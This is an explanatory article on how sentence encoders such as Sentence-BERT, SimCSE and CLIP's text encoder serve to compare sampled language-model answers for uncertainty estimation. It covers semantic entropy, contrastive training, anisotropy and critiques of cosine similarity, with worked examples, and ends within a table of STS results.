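# Sentence-BERT, CLIP text encoders and related models as measures of similarity between AI outputs

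## What does it mean to compare a model's answers with a sentence encoder?

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a whole text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a computer can compare two texts by comparing their embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) introduced a widely used encoder of the same name, which Reimers and Gurevych intended for search and clustering. Another encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI built in 2021 to match images with captions. Researchers have since also used encoders to help estimate how unsure a large language model is of its answer.

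The same question is put to the language model several times to measure how much the responses differ in meaning. The model has a stable answer if the responses agree, and is probably guessing if they vary widely. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) breaks the procedure into three steps, which are to sample the responses, score the similarity of each pair, and combine the scores into one number for uncertainty. The sentence encoder supplies the pair scores. The procedure doesn't require access to the language model's internals, so it can be used with the many commercial models that return only text.

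### Why not count shared words?

Suppose someone asks a model for the largest city in the UK and samples three responses. The first is "London is the biggest city in the UK", the second is "The largest city in the UK is London", and the third is "Birmingham is the biggest city in the UK". The first two come from an example in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024). They give the same answer in different words, while the third gives a different answer.

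Jaccard similarity, one of the simplest word-based measures, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The London sentences share six words out of eight, which gives 0.75. The first London sentence and the Birmingham sentence also share six out of eight, so the paraphrase and the contradiction get the same score. A bare "London" scores only one in seven against the full sentence, although both give the same answer. Lin and colleagues add that the measure ignores word order and fails to capture negation.

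The language model's own probabilities have a related defect. A model writes in tokens, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes as word-pieces of often three or four characters. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The sampling temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Some draws determine whether the answer is London or Birmingham, and others only whether the adjective is "biggest" or "largest". Grewal and colleagues point out that a score that adds up token probabilities mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording.

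### From tokens to one vector

An encoder also starts from tokens, but it doesn't generate text. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and the layers of a transformer network update that vector using the vectors of other tokens. GPT-style models use only the tokens before it. BERT, the 2018 Google model on which Sentence-BERT is built, uses the text on both sides, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. After BERT's 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version, each token's vector reflects its context.

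The encoder produces one vector per token, so longer responses have more vectors. Pooling reduces them to a single vector. For example, if a text has three tokens whose final vectors are (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 0), mean pooling averages each position and gives (2, 2). Max pooling keeps the largest value in each position and gives (3, 4). A third method keeps only the vector of CLS, a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text. Reimers and Gurevych tried all three and made the mean their default. Real embeddings are much longer, with 768 numbers in the base version of BERT.

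The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (8, 6) does not change the similarity, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have a similarity of −1.

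The angle between two embeddings reflects how similar the texts are in meaning only if training has arranged the embeddings that way. Most modern encoders learn this arrangement through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matched texts together and pushes those of unmatched texts apart.

The standard test of whether the arrangement has worked is semantic textual similarity, or STS. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 for closeness of meaning. The STS benchmark, for example, has 8,628 pairs from captions, news and forums. Researchers rank the pairs by human rating and again by cosine similarity, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

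Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a good STS result does not establish which cosine value counts as "the same answer". Suppose people rate three pairs 5, 3 and 0, and an encoder gives them cosines of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the unrelated pair scores 0.88. Semantic equivalence, in the sense of giving the same answer, is also stricter than the semantic similarity STS measures, which gives credit for partial likeness. A rater could fairly give the London and Birmingham sentences a middling score because they share a topic and nearly all their words, but they are incompatible as answers to the question.

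### Reading texts apart or together

A sentence encoder processes each text separately from the text it will be compared with. A cross-encoder takes both texts at once and outputs a score for the pair, so its layers can match words in one against words in the other.

A cross-encoder, which reads both texts together, tends to be more accurate than a sentence encoder, though often not by much. In Reimers and Gurevych's tests on the STS benchmark, the best BERT cross-encoder reached a Spearman correlation of 88.77, against 86.10 for the Sentence-BERT encoder with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the two, trained on less data, scored about the same. The gap was wider when the models rated whether two arguments from online debates make the same claim for the same reasons, on a topic absent from training. On this harder task, the large cross-encoder scored 60.34 and the encoder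 53.10.

Encoding texts separately saves computation. For n texts, a sentence encoder needs n passes through the network, plus a little arithmetic on the vectors. A cross-encoder needs a pass for every pair, which is n(n − 1)/2 passes, or n(n − 1) if it processes each pair in both orders. Reimers and Gurevych give the example of finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences. BERT takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor to process all 49,995,000 pairs. Sentence-BERT encodes the 10,000 sentences in about 5 seconds and compares them in a hundredth of a second.

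Uncertainty estimation works at a much smaller scale. Comparing 20 responses takes 20 encodings with a sentence encoder, or 190 pair readings with a cross-encoder, or 380 if it reads each pair in both directions. At the rate behind the 65-hour figure, just under five milliseconds a pair, 380 readings take about two seconds. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, needed 30 to 50 seconds to sample 20 responses from their language models. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that running the language model accounts for most of the computation. Ao and colleagues' own method, which uses CLIP's text encoder, took about 2.3 seconds per text pair, compared with 1.2 for its cross-encoder rival. Speed made Sentence-BERT attractive for search, but it is a weak reason to prefer an encoder here, so the case for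 one has to rest on how well its scores work.

### Entailment classifiers and semantic entropy

The competing method in that comparison was an entailment classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This cross-encoder takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis most likely true, contradiction if it makes it most likely false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, "The team is on vacation" entails "The team is not in the office."

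Entailment can hold in only one direction. If a service launched on 1 October 1998, it launched in 1998, but knowing the year doesn't tell you the day. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore treats two responses as equivalent only if each entails the other. The paper bases semantic entropy on this rule, and sentence encoders are a possible replacement for that method.

The method uses a classifier named DeBERTa-large to check whether sampled responses entail each other. The question is placed in front of each response, because "Paris" alone entails nothing without it. Responses that entail each other go into one group. Equivalence is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), so the classifier needs to compare a new response with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand to test this step and found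 the classifier right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage.

The last step is to compute the entropy over groups, where p(c) is the total probability of the responses in group c:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 (in natural logarithms). If the second response is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. But the two Paris responses form one group with probability 0.9, so semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

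When a model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which p(c) is the share of responses in group c. The three responses about the UK's largest city split two to one, which gives an entropy of 0.64. Treating every wording as a separate answer would have given 1.10. Farquhar and colleagues also changed the entailment step. They compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5 with a short prompt, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

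### How to judge an uncertainty score

A useful uncertainty score is high when the model is wrong and low when it is right. Testing one requires questions with known answers and a rule for marking responses. Kuhn and colleagues mark a response correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer by their longest common sequence of words, is above 0.3. The table shows a made-up test of six questions, ordered from most to least uncertain. For each question, the last column gives the model's accuracy if it answers only that question and those below it.

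| Uncertainty score | Model's answer | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | wrong | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | right | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | right | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | right | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | right | 1 | 1.00 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs. The wrong answer at 0.80 scores higher than all four right answers, and the one at 0.20 scores higher than two. Six out of eight gives an AUROC of 0.75, while guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so an uncertainty score can do well without being a probability.

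AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is calculated from the last column of the table. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) described these curves in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* for classifiers that may decline to classify, with medical data in mind. The usual calculation, which *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) sets out, joins the points with straight lines and takes the area beneath. With thousands of questions, a plain average of the column gives nearly the same figure. In the toy example, that average is 0.81. Rejecting both wrong answers first would have given 0.91, the best possible, and rejecting at random would give 0.67 on average, which is the model's accuracy.

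That last figure is a reason to interpret AUARC carefully, because a more accurate model gets a higher value even from a worthless uncertainty score. When Xia and colleagues tested a model on science questions that it answered with about 95% accuracy, most of the methods they compared had nearly the same AUARC.

Semantic entropy did fairly well by these measures. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten responses per question, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that treats each wording as a separate answer. Earlier results from Kuhn and colleagues suggest why. On TriviaQA, their largest model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings in ten responses when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.83 for semantic entropy.

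### The case for an encoder instead

All of this depends on how the answers are grouped, and two-way entailment can be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model gave the full date twice and the year alone once. The classifier put the full date and the year in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a probable fabrication.

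Grewal and colleagues collected similar cases. "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" fail the two-way test with DeBERTa, although their Sentence-BERT embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.974. Two descriptions of what happens to heated ice also fail, with a similarity of 0.893, as do two descriptions of what mammals have in common, with a similarity of 0.927. Grewal and colleagues propose dropping the groups and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, so that a small difference in wording lowers the similarity slightly instead of creating a new meaning. Ao and colleagues doubt that the classifier's outputs, which are probabilities of three labels, carry enough information about meaning to group responses well. Entailment classifiers were still the usual choice at the end of 2025, according to *Improving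 Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), which makes the same complaint about sensitivity to wording for models that answer questions about images.

Grewal and colleagues' three pairs illustrate the complaint, but the two responses in each pair agree. The pairs show that cosine similarity stays high when only the wording changes. For an uncertainty estimate, it also has to fall when the answer changes, for example from London to Birmingham, and the pairs include no such case.

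## How does contrastive training make cosine similarity track meaning?

Contrastive training starts from pairs of texts. A positive pair is two texts that should get similar embeddings, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. A negative is a text whose embedding should be further away. The training formula contains no definition of meaning, so whether an encoder separates the London sentence from the Birmingham one depends on the pairs it was trained on and on what the underlying language model had already learned.

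### The loss and its temperature

Training goes through the data in batches of N positive pairs. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, write the contrastive loss for text i as

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

Here hᵢ is the embedding of the text and hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its partner. The loss temperature τ divides every cosine and is unrelated to the sampling temperature of a language model. The sum runs over all N partners in the batch, including the text's own. The other N − 1 serve as negatives. These in-batch negatives add almost no computation, because the encoder has to process them anyway as partners of other texts.

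The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of N candidates, if the chance of picking each is proportional to exp(cos/τ). The loss is close to 0 when the right partner has nearly all the probability, and it is log N (4.16 for a batch of 64) when all candidates have the same cosine.

Suppose the loss temperature is 0.05, the positive has a cosine of 0.80, and there is only one negative. Dividing by the temperature turns 0.80 into 16. If the negative has a cosine of 0.30, that becomes 6, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00005. If the negative has a cosine of 0.75, that becomes 15, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31.

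The size of each correction to the network depends on the slope of the loss. For a negative, the slope is its share of the probability divided by τ. This is about 5.4 for the negative at 0.75 and 0.0009 for the one at 0.30, a ratio of almost 6,000. With a loss temperature of 1, the slopes would be 0.49 and 0.38, so the two negatives would count almost equally. A low loss temperature therefore concentrates training on hard negatives, which closely resemble the text.

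An encoder learns fine distinctions from batches that contain similar sentences with different meanings, but random batches seldom contain any. If a sentence about British cities shares a batch with 63 sentences on topics such as football and chemistry, the encoder only has to tell the topics apart. Once it can do that, the loss is near zero and training makes hardly any further corrections. Such a batch wouldn't teach the encoder to separate a sentence about London from a similar one about Birmingham.

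The loss also depends only on differences between cosines, because adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. For example, the loss is the same whether a positive pair has a cosine of 0.80 and a negative pair 0.75, or the two have cosines of 0.40 and 0.35. So the loss, like the STS correlation, doesn't determine which cosine value means "the same answer".

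### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss becomes as the number of negatives M grows. They scale every embedding f(x) to length 1, which puts it on the surface of a sphere and makes the dot product equal to the cosine. After subtracting log M, which would otherwise grow without limit, the loss approaches

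−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E[log E[exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)]]

where E means an average. The left-hand term averages over positive pairs (x, y), and it is lowest when the two texts of every pair have identical embeddings. Wang and Isola call this property alignment. The right-hand term compares each text with random texts x⁻. It is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, a property they call uniformity. The distance from this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

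They also define a measure of each property, and lower is better for both:

alignment = E[‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α], over positive pairs

uniformity = log E[exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)], over random pairs

Gao and colleagues set both α and t to 2. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so positive pairs with a cosine of 0.80 have an alignment of 0.4. Uniformity is 0 if all embeddings coincide and −4 if random pairs are all at right angles. The average cosine would be a poor measure of spread, because it is zero both for an even spread and for embeddings split equally between two opposite poles of the sphere. The uniformity of that split is only −0.69, because the exponential puts most of the weight on pairs that are close together.

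Wang and Isola found that image and text encoders with better alignment and uniformity also did better on downstream tasks. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern for scores on semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks.

The theorem describes infinitely many negatives, and on a finite dataset no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. A bigger limitation for anyone comparing a model's responses is that the theorem takes the positive pairs as given. It holds whether they are paraphrases, consecutive sentences, or statements matched with their denials, and in each case perfect alignment gives the paired texts a cosine of 1. In image work, researchers usually make positive pairs by altering one item in two ways, which they call augmentation. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) points out that the choice of augmentations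 implicitly defines the similarity the encoder learns.

The ideal solution also has only two levels of similarity. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* that, for a training set of n items, the best possible encoder gives every positive pair a cosine of 1 and every negative pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for four items and practically 0 for a million. A near-paraphrase treated as a negative therefore gets the same cosine as an unrelated sentence.

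Real encoders do produce degrees of similarity, probably in part because they can't reach this ideal. The proof requires embeddings with at least n − 1 numbers, but the base version of BERT has only 768, and there may be a million training sentences. With so few dimensions, an encoder has to place sentences by features they share. It also starts from a pretrained language model, in which related sentences already have something in common.

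Some of the variation among cosines is unrelated to content. Lee and colleagues show that when batches are fixed, training pushes negatives from the same batch further apart than negatives from different batches. In their image experiments with random batches, the variance of the cosine between negatives was 0.140 for batches of 512 and 0.165 for batches of 32.

### Why unrelated texts can have high cosines

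Language models not trained for similarity often produce embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone rather than spreading out uniformly. This crowding, called anisotropy, gives even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity.

When all embeddings share one large number and their other numbers are small, every cosine falls in a narrow range just below 1. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. Without the first number they would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Even (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which are opposites apart from the first number, have a cosine of 0.98.

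Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the effect in 19 encoders. It was most extreme in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. A single coordinate held 41% of the variance in its embeddings, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Parupudi classed nine of the encoders as crowded, most of them plain language models. Across seven datasets of sentence pairs, cosine similarity had an average Spearman correlation with the human labels of 0.324 for the crowded encoders and 0.602 for the well-spread ones.

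Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder's embeddings. This raised the correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 for the crowded encoders, while removing ten random directions changed it little. For the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried useful information. Comparing the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings also worked better for the crowded encoders, because one giant coordinate then counts only as the highest rank.

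Contrastive training reduces crowding because a crowded encoder can't get a low loss. If unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.996, a positive pair can score at most 0.004 higher, since the maximum is 1. With a loss temperature of 0.05 and 63 negatives, the loss is at least 4.08, only slightly below the 4.16 from random guessing. Training can lower the loss much further only by moving unrelated texts apart.

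Gao and colleagues give a more formal argument, based on the matrix of dot products between all pairs of embeddings. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the embeddings lies along each main direction, and their total is fixed because every embedding has length 1. Minimising the uniformity term also minimises an upper bound on the sum of the matrix's entries. If the entries are all positive, as they mostly are in a crowded space, that sum is at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue. Lowering the sum therefore reduces how much of the embeddings lies along the dominant direction and increases how much lies along the others.

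The loss doesn't force the encoder to spread texts out fully. At a loss temperature of 0.05, positives with a cosine of 0.9 and 63 negatives at 0.4 give a loss below 0.003. At a temperature of 0.01, negatives at 0.8 give the same loss, so the encoder can do well in training while unrelated texts keep a cosine of 0.8. This may be why contrastive training sometimes leaves an encoder's embeddings crowded together. Parupudi found one such case, E5-Mistral, but didn't test the role of the loss temperature. The multilingual version of BERT, by contrast, was well spread without any contrastive training. Measuring an encoder's spread is therefore safer than inferring it from how the encoder was trained.

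### SimCSE: learning from one sentence at a time

SimCSE, by Gao and colleagues, shows that positive pairs don't require paraphrases or human labels. In its unsupervised version, the encoder processes the same sentence twice to produce each pair.

The two embeddings of a sentence differ slightly because of dropout, a standard part of training in which the network sets a random share of its internal values to zero, by default one in ten. Each pass zeroes a different random set. The loss pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from those of the other sentences in the batch. Gao and colleagues trained BERT this way on a million random sentences from English Wikipedia, in batches of 64. The trained model reached a Spearman correlation of 82.5 on the development part of the STS benchmark (STS-B), the part researchers use to compare settings.

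When Gao and colleagues used the same dropout mask for both passes, the score fell to 43.6. The two embeddings of a sentence are then identical, so their cosine is 1 whatever the encoder does. The alignment half of the loss is therefore constant, and training only pushes different sentences apart. Pairs of real sentences that people had rated above 4 out of 5 for similarity also drifted apart during this training. With different masks, these pairs stayed close while the embeddings as a whole spread out. The amount of dropout matters too. The score was 71.1 with dropout off and 71.0 with half of the values zeroed.

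Changing the words instead worked less well. Deleting one word gave 75.9, and replacing a word with a synonym gave 77.4. Using the next sentence as the partner gave 67.1. One explanation is that training treats the two sentences in each pair as having the same meaning when they may not. Deleting "not", for example, produces a positive pair with opposite meanings.

Unsupervised SimCSE's training pairs never match two different sentences that mean the same thing, so the model can't have learned from them that "biggest" and "largest" are close; that knowledge must have come from BERT's pretraining. Gao and colleagues found that plain BERT embeddings already have good alignment but are badly crowded together, and they describe the pretrained starting point as crucial. Contrastive training spreads the embeddings out so that cosine similarity can reflect distinctions that were already there. On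 seven STS test sets, the average correlation rose from 56.7 for averaged BERT embeddings to 76.3 for unsupervised SimCSE.

### Adding contradictions, and what STS overlooks

The supervised version adds human judgments from two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For each premise, annotators wrote one sentence that is definitely true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For "A man is playing a guitar on stage", these might be "A man is playing an instrument", "The man is famous" and "The stage is empty".

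Gao and colleagues first used the premise and the true sentence as the positive pair, and the model scored 84.9 on the STS-B development set. Adding the false sentences as hard negatives, each of which adds a term to the denominator of the loss, raised the score to 86.2. Adding the sentences that might be true as further negatives lowered it to 85.3. The final supervised model averaged 81.6 on the seven test sets.

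This addresses the problem of random batches, because the false sentence usually stays on the topic of the premise and the encoder has to use some other difference. The true sentences also help, because they share fewer words with their premises (39% overlap) than do pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora (60%) or pairs of machine-translated paraphrases (55%), so an encoder gains less from matching words.

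Gao and colleagues also compared several datasets as the source of positive pairs, using 134,000 pairs from each and no hard negatives.

| Positive pairs | STS-B development score |
|---|---|
| Premise and a sentence that must be true | 84.1 |
| Premise and a sentence that might be true | 82.6 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 81.8 |
| Two captions of the same photo | 81.5 |
| Machine-translated paraphrases | 79.7 |
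| Premise and a sentence that must be false | 77.5 |

The last row matters most for comparing a model's answers. Training on those pairs pulls each statement towards a sentence that contradicts it, so the resulting encoder would be very bad at judging whether two responses agree. It still scores 77.5, which is below the 82.5 of the version trained without labels but above the 75.9 from deleting one word. Using all 314,000 contradictions raised the score only to 77.6.

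This is probably because STS gives partial credit for a shared topic. A contradiction written for a premise tends to mention the same people and things, so an encoder that places the two close together still ranks most STS pairs sensibly. Part of the 77.5 must also come from BERT's pretraining and the spreading effect, which don't depend on good positives. But the choice of positives clearly matters, since training on next-sentence pairs scored only 67.1. STS scores also reflect contradiction to some extent, since replacing true sentences with false ones lowered the score by 6.6 points.

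A good STS score is weak evidence that an encoder can tell incompatible answers apart, so the 1.3-point gain from hard negatives may understate how much they changed the cosines between contradictory sentences. Testing this would require measuring those cosines directly.

### What the cosine measures in theory

If training reached its ideal, cosine similarity would measure how often two texts occur as a positive pair. The relevant quantity is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

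PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together as a positive pair, and p(x) p(y) is the probability if the pairing were random. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that, for a family of contrastive methods that includes SimCSE, the ideal dot product equals the PMI plus an offset. In the loss above, the dot product corresponds to the cosine divided by τ. If two texts form a pair eight times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 8, or 2.08. At a loss temperature τ of 0.05, their cosine would be about 0.10 higher than that of two texts that pair up only at the chance rate.

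The offset cancels in the loss, so training can't determine it, as *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) also notes. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) concludes that the trained scores therefore give the ratio of probabilities only up to a constant factor. They can rank a text's neighbours, but they can't measure how far above chance any of them is.

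Taken literally, this account fails for unsupervised SimCSE, because two different sentences never form a positive pair and so their PMI is minus infinity. The useful cosines between different sentences arise because the encoder does not reach the ideal, as in Lee and colleagues' theorem.

Two encoders can also agree on which texts are closer and still give very different cosines. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Plato to Aristotle* for a simplified model with a finite set of items. Suppose an encoder in this model, trained with the contrastive loss, gives two pairs cosines of 0.30 and 0.80. An encoder trained at half the loss temperature would give the same pairs 0.65 and 0.90. If the first encoder's loss temperature was 0.5, one trained with the spectral contrastive loss, another common objective, would give them about 0.25 and 0.67. All three encoders rank the pairs in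 the same order. Shi and colleagues report that trained networks outside the model's assumptions contradict several of its predictions, so its formulas can't convert one real encoder's scores into another's. But the example illustrates why a cutoff such as 0.9 may not carry over from one encoder to another.

The change of scale can affect which question looks more uncertain, because uncertainty methods often average the cosines of several pairs. Suppose two pairs of responses to question A have cosines of 0.90 and 0.30, while two pairs for question B both have cosines of 0.62. The averages are 0.60 and 0.62, so A looks more uncertain. Under the spectral loss in Shi and colleagues' model, the averages become about 0.53 and 0.47, so B looks more uncertain, even though the order of the individual pairs hasn't changed. Halving the loss temperature wouldn't cause this reversal, because it moves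 every cosine halfway towards 1 and so keeps the averages in the same order.

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study when contrastive training recovers the true distances between items, assuming that a few hidden factors generate the data. In their idealised setting, it does so if the two members of a positive pair can differ in every factor. If some factor is always the same in both, a distorted arrangement of the items gets a lower loss than the true one. The distortion shrinks distances along the factors that vary within pairs, which brings positives closer together while reducing the overall spread only slightly.

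They tested this on artificial data, using three-dimensional hidden vectors and five ways of generating observations from them. When every factor could vary, a general-purpose network recovered the hidden vectors with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.99. When one factor stayed fixed within pairs, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and to 0.72 in the fifth. Networks built to match how the data was generated still reached at least 0.88 in the four cases where such a network was available. So the encoder's design can make up for pairs that carry too little information.

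Zaliaduonis and colleagues didn't test text, but their result suggests how text encoders would behave. If positive pairs vary the wording and keep the facts fixed, the encoder should shrink differences in wording, as comparing answers requires. But some pairs also vary things that matter. A premise and a sentence it entails often differ in detail. For example, the premise may give a full date and the entailed sentence only the year. Training on such pairs teaches the encoder to discount that detail, although it may be what a question asks for.

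### Is cosine similarity the right measure at all?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, who work at Netflix, make the best-known criticism of cosine similarity in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They study linear models of the kind used in recommender systems, which give each user and each item an embedding and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two.

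Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first number of each film by 3 and divide the user's first number by 3, the scores stay the same, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Rescaling the second number instead gives −0.8. Under one common training objective, all of these solutions are equally good, so the cosine between the films is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues even find a solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. A different objective, which penalises the size of the user and item embeddings separately, gives unique cosines, but it is unclear whether they are the best ones.

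The proof covers linear models trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues write that they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but they don't demonstrate any. One remedy they suggest is training on cosine similarity itself, as the contrastive loss above does.

Bouhsine's reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), centres on that. Bouhsine accepts the result for models trained on dot products, even if their embeddings are scaled to length 1 afterwards, but argues that scaling them inside the loss removes the freedom to rescale. The proof overlooks special arrangements of vectors in which stretching one coordinate and shrinking another cancel out, leaving every vector at length 1.

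A sentence encoder trained with the loss above processes both texts with the same network, so no second set of embeddings can cancel out a rescaling. The loss uses the same kind of cosines that people later use to compare texts, so a rescaling that changed the differences between those cosines would normally change the loss too. This argument doesn't automatically apply to the original Sentence-BERT, which learned mainly through a classifier, or to CLIP, whose loss compares texts only with images.

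Training on cosines does not answer other objections to cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, and *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming the length carries no useful information. Word frequency can also affect the cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on pairs of word uses with the same meaning, in which the cosine fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, the cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as another. This result is for single words, and the effect may partly average out over whole sentences.

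A more basic objection is that similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kannan, Park and Veitch (2026), in *Anchor Divergence for Semantic Geometry in Contrastive Learning*, use the example of dog photos, which can be alike in breed, background or clothing. Cosine similarity combines all of these in one fixed way. The paper's method leaves the embeddings unchanged and compares two images by how strongly each one matches each of a set of short texts about the relevant aspect, such as the names of breeds.

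They also tried this on chest X-rays, where the task was to retrieve other images with the same medical finding. Retrieval quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was an average of 0.013 higher than with cosine similarity across 13 findings. The largest gain was 0.047, for fluid around the lungs, and a few findings had no gain.

The experiments compare images with images, but the same difficulty arises with a model's answers. Someone who asks for the largest city in the UK cares which city the response names, not whether it says "biggest" or "largest". For someone who asks for a synonym of "large", the adjective is the answer. An encoder that receives only the responses gives these differences the same weight for both people.

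## How does Sentence-BERT differ from plain BERT and from newer sentence encoders?

BERT, Sentence-BERT and newer encoders all produce an embedding by pooling token vectors. They differ mainly in their training. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words, Reimers and Gurevych created Sentence-BERT by training BERT further to classify pairs of sentences, and most later encoders learn from a contrastive loss.

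### Why plain BERT compares texts badly

To train BERT, Google's researchers chose 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and replaced most of them with a mask token. BERT had to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. For example, if "largest" is masked in "London is the largest city in the UK", BERT should give a high probability to "largest", and probably to "biggest" too. The loss is the average of −log p over the chosen tokens, where p is the probability BERT gives to the original.

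BERT also had a second training task. Each passage had two parts, and half the time the second part came from somewhere else in the training text. A classifier used the final CLS vector to predict whether the second part followed the first.

Neither of BERT's pretraining tasks compares the embeddings of two texts. BERT predicts a hidden word from the vector at that word's position, so the loss never uses the mean over all positions. The loss uses the CLS vector only for a yes-or-no prediction about two passages that BERT processes together.

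A short calculation shows how little this training constrains the cosine. The layers that turn a final token vector h into a prediction begin by computing Wh + b, where W is a matrix of trained weights and b is a trained vector. Suppose we add the same vector c to every h and replace b with b − Wc. Then

W(h + c) + (b − Wc) = Wh + b

so every prediction stays the same, and so does the loss. But the cosines change. If c is large, all the embeddings share a large component and every cosine moves towards 1, which is one cause of anisotropy. BERT's training does nothing to prevent this, whereas contrastive training usually reduces it.

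Reimers and Gurevych measured how much this matters on seven STS datasets, without training any of their own models on STS ratings. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between cosine similarity and the human ratings.

| Embedding | Average over seven STS datasets |
|---|---|
| BERT, CLS vector | 29.19 |
| BERT, average of token vectors | 54.81 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 61.32 |
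| InferSent | 65.01 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.89 |
| Sentence-BERT, large size | 76.55 |

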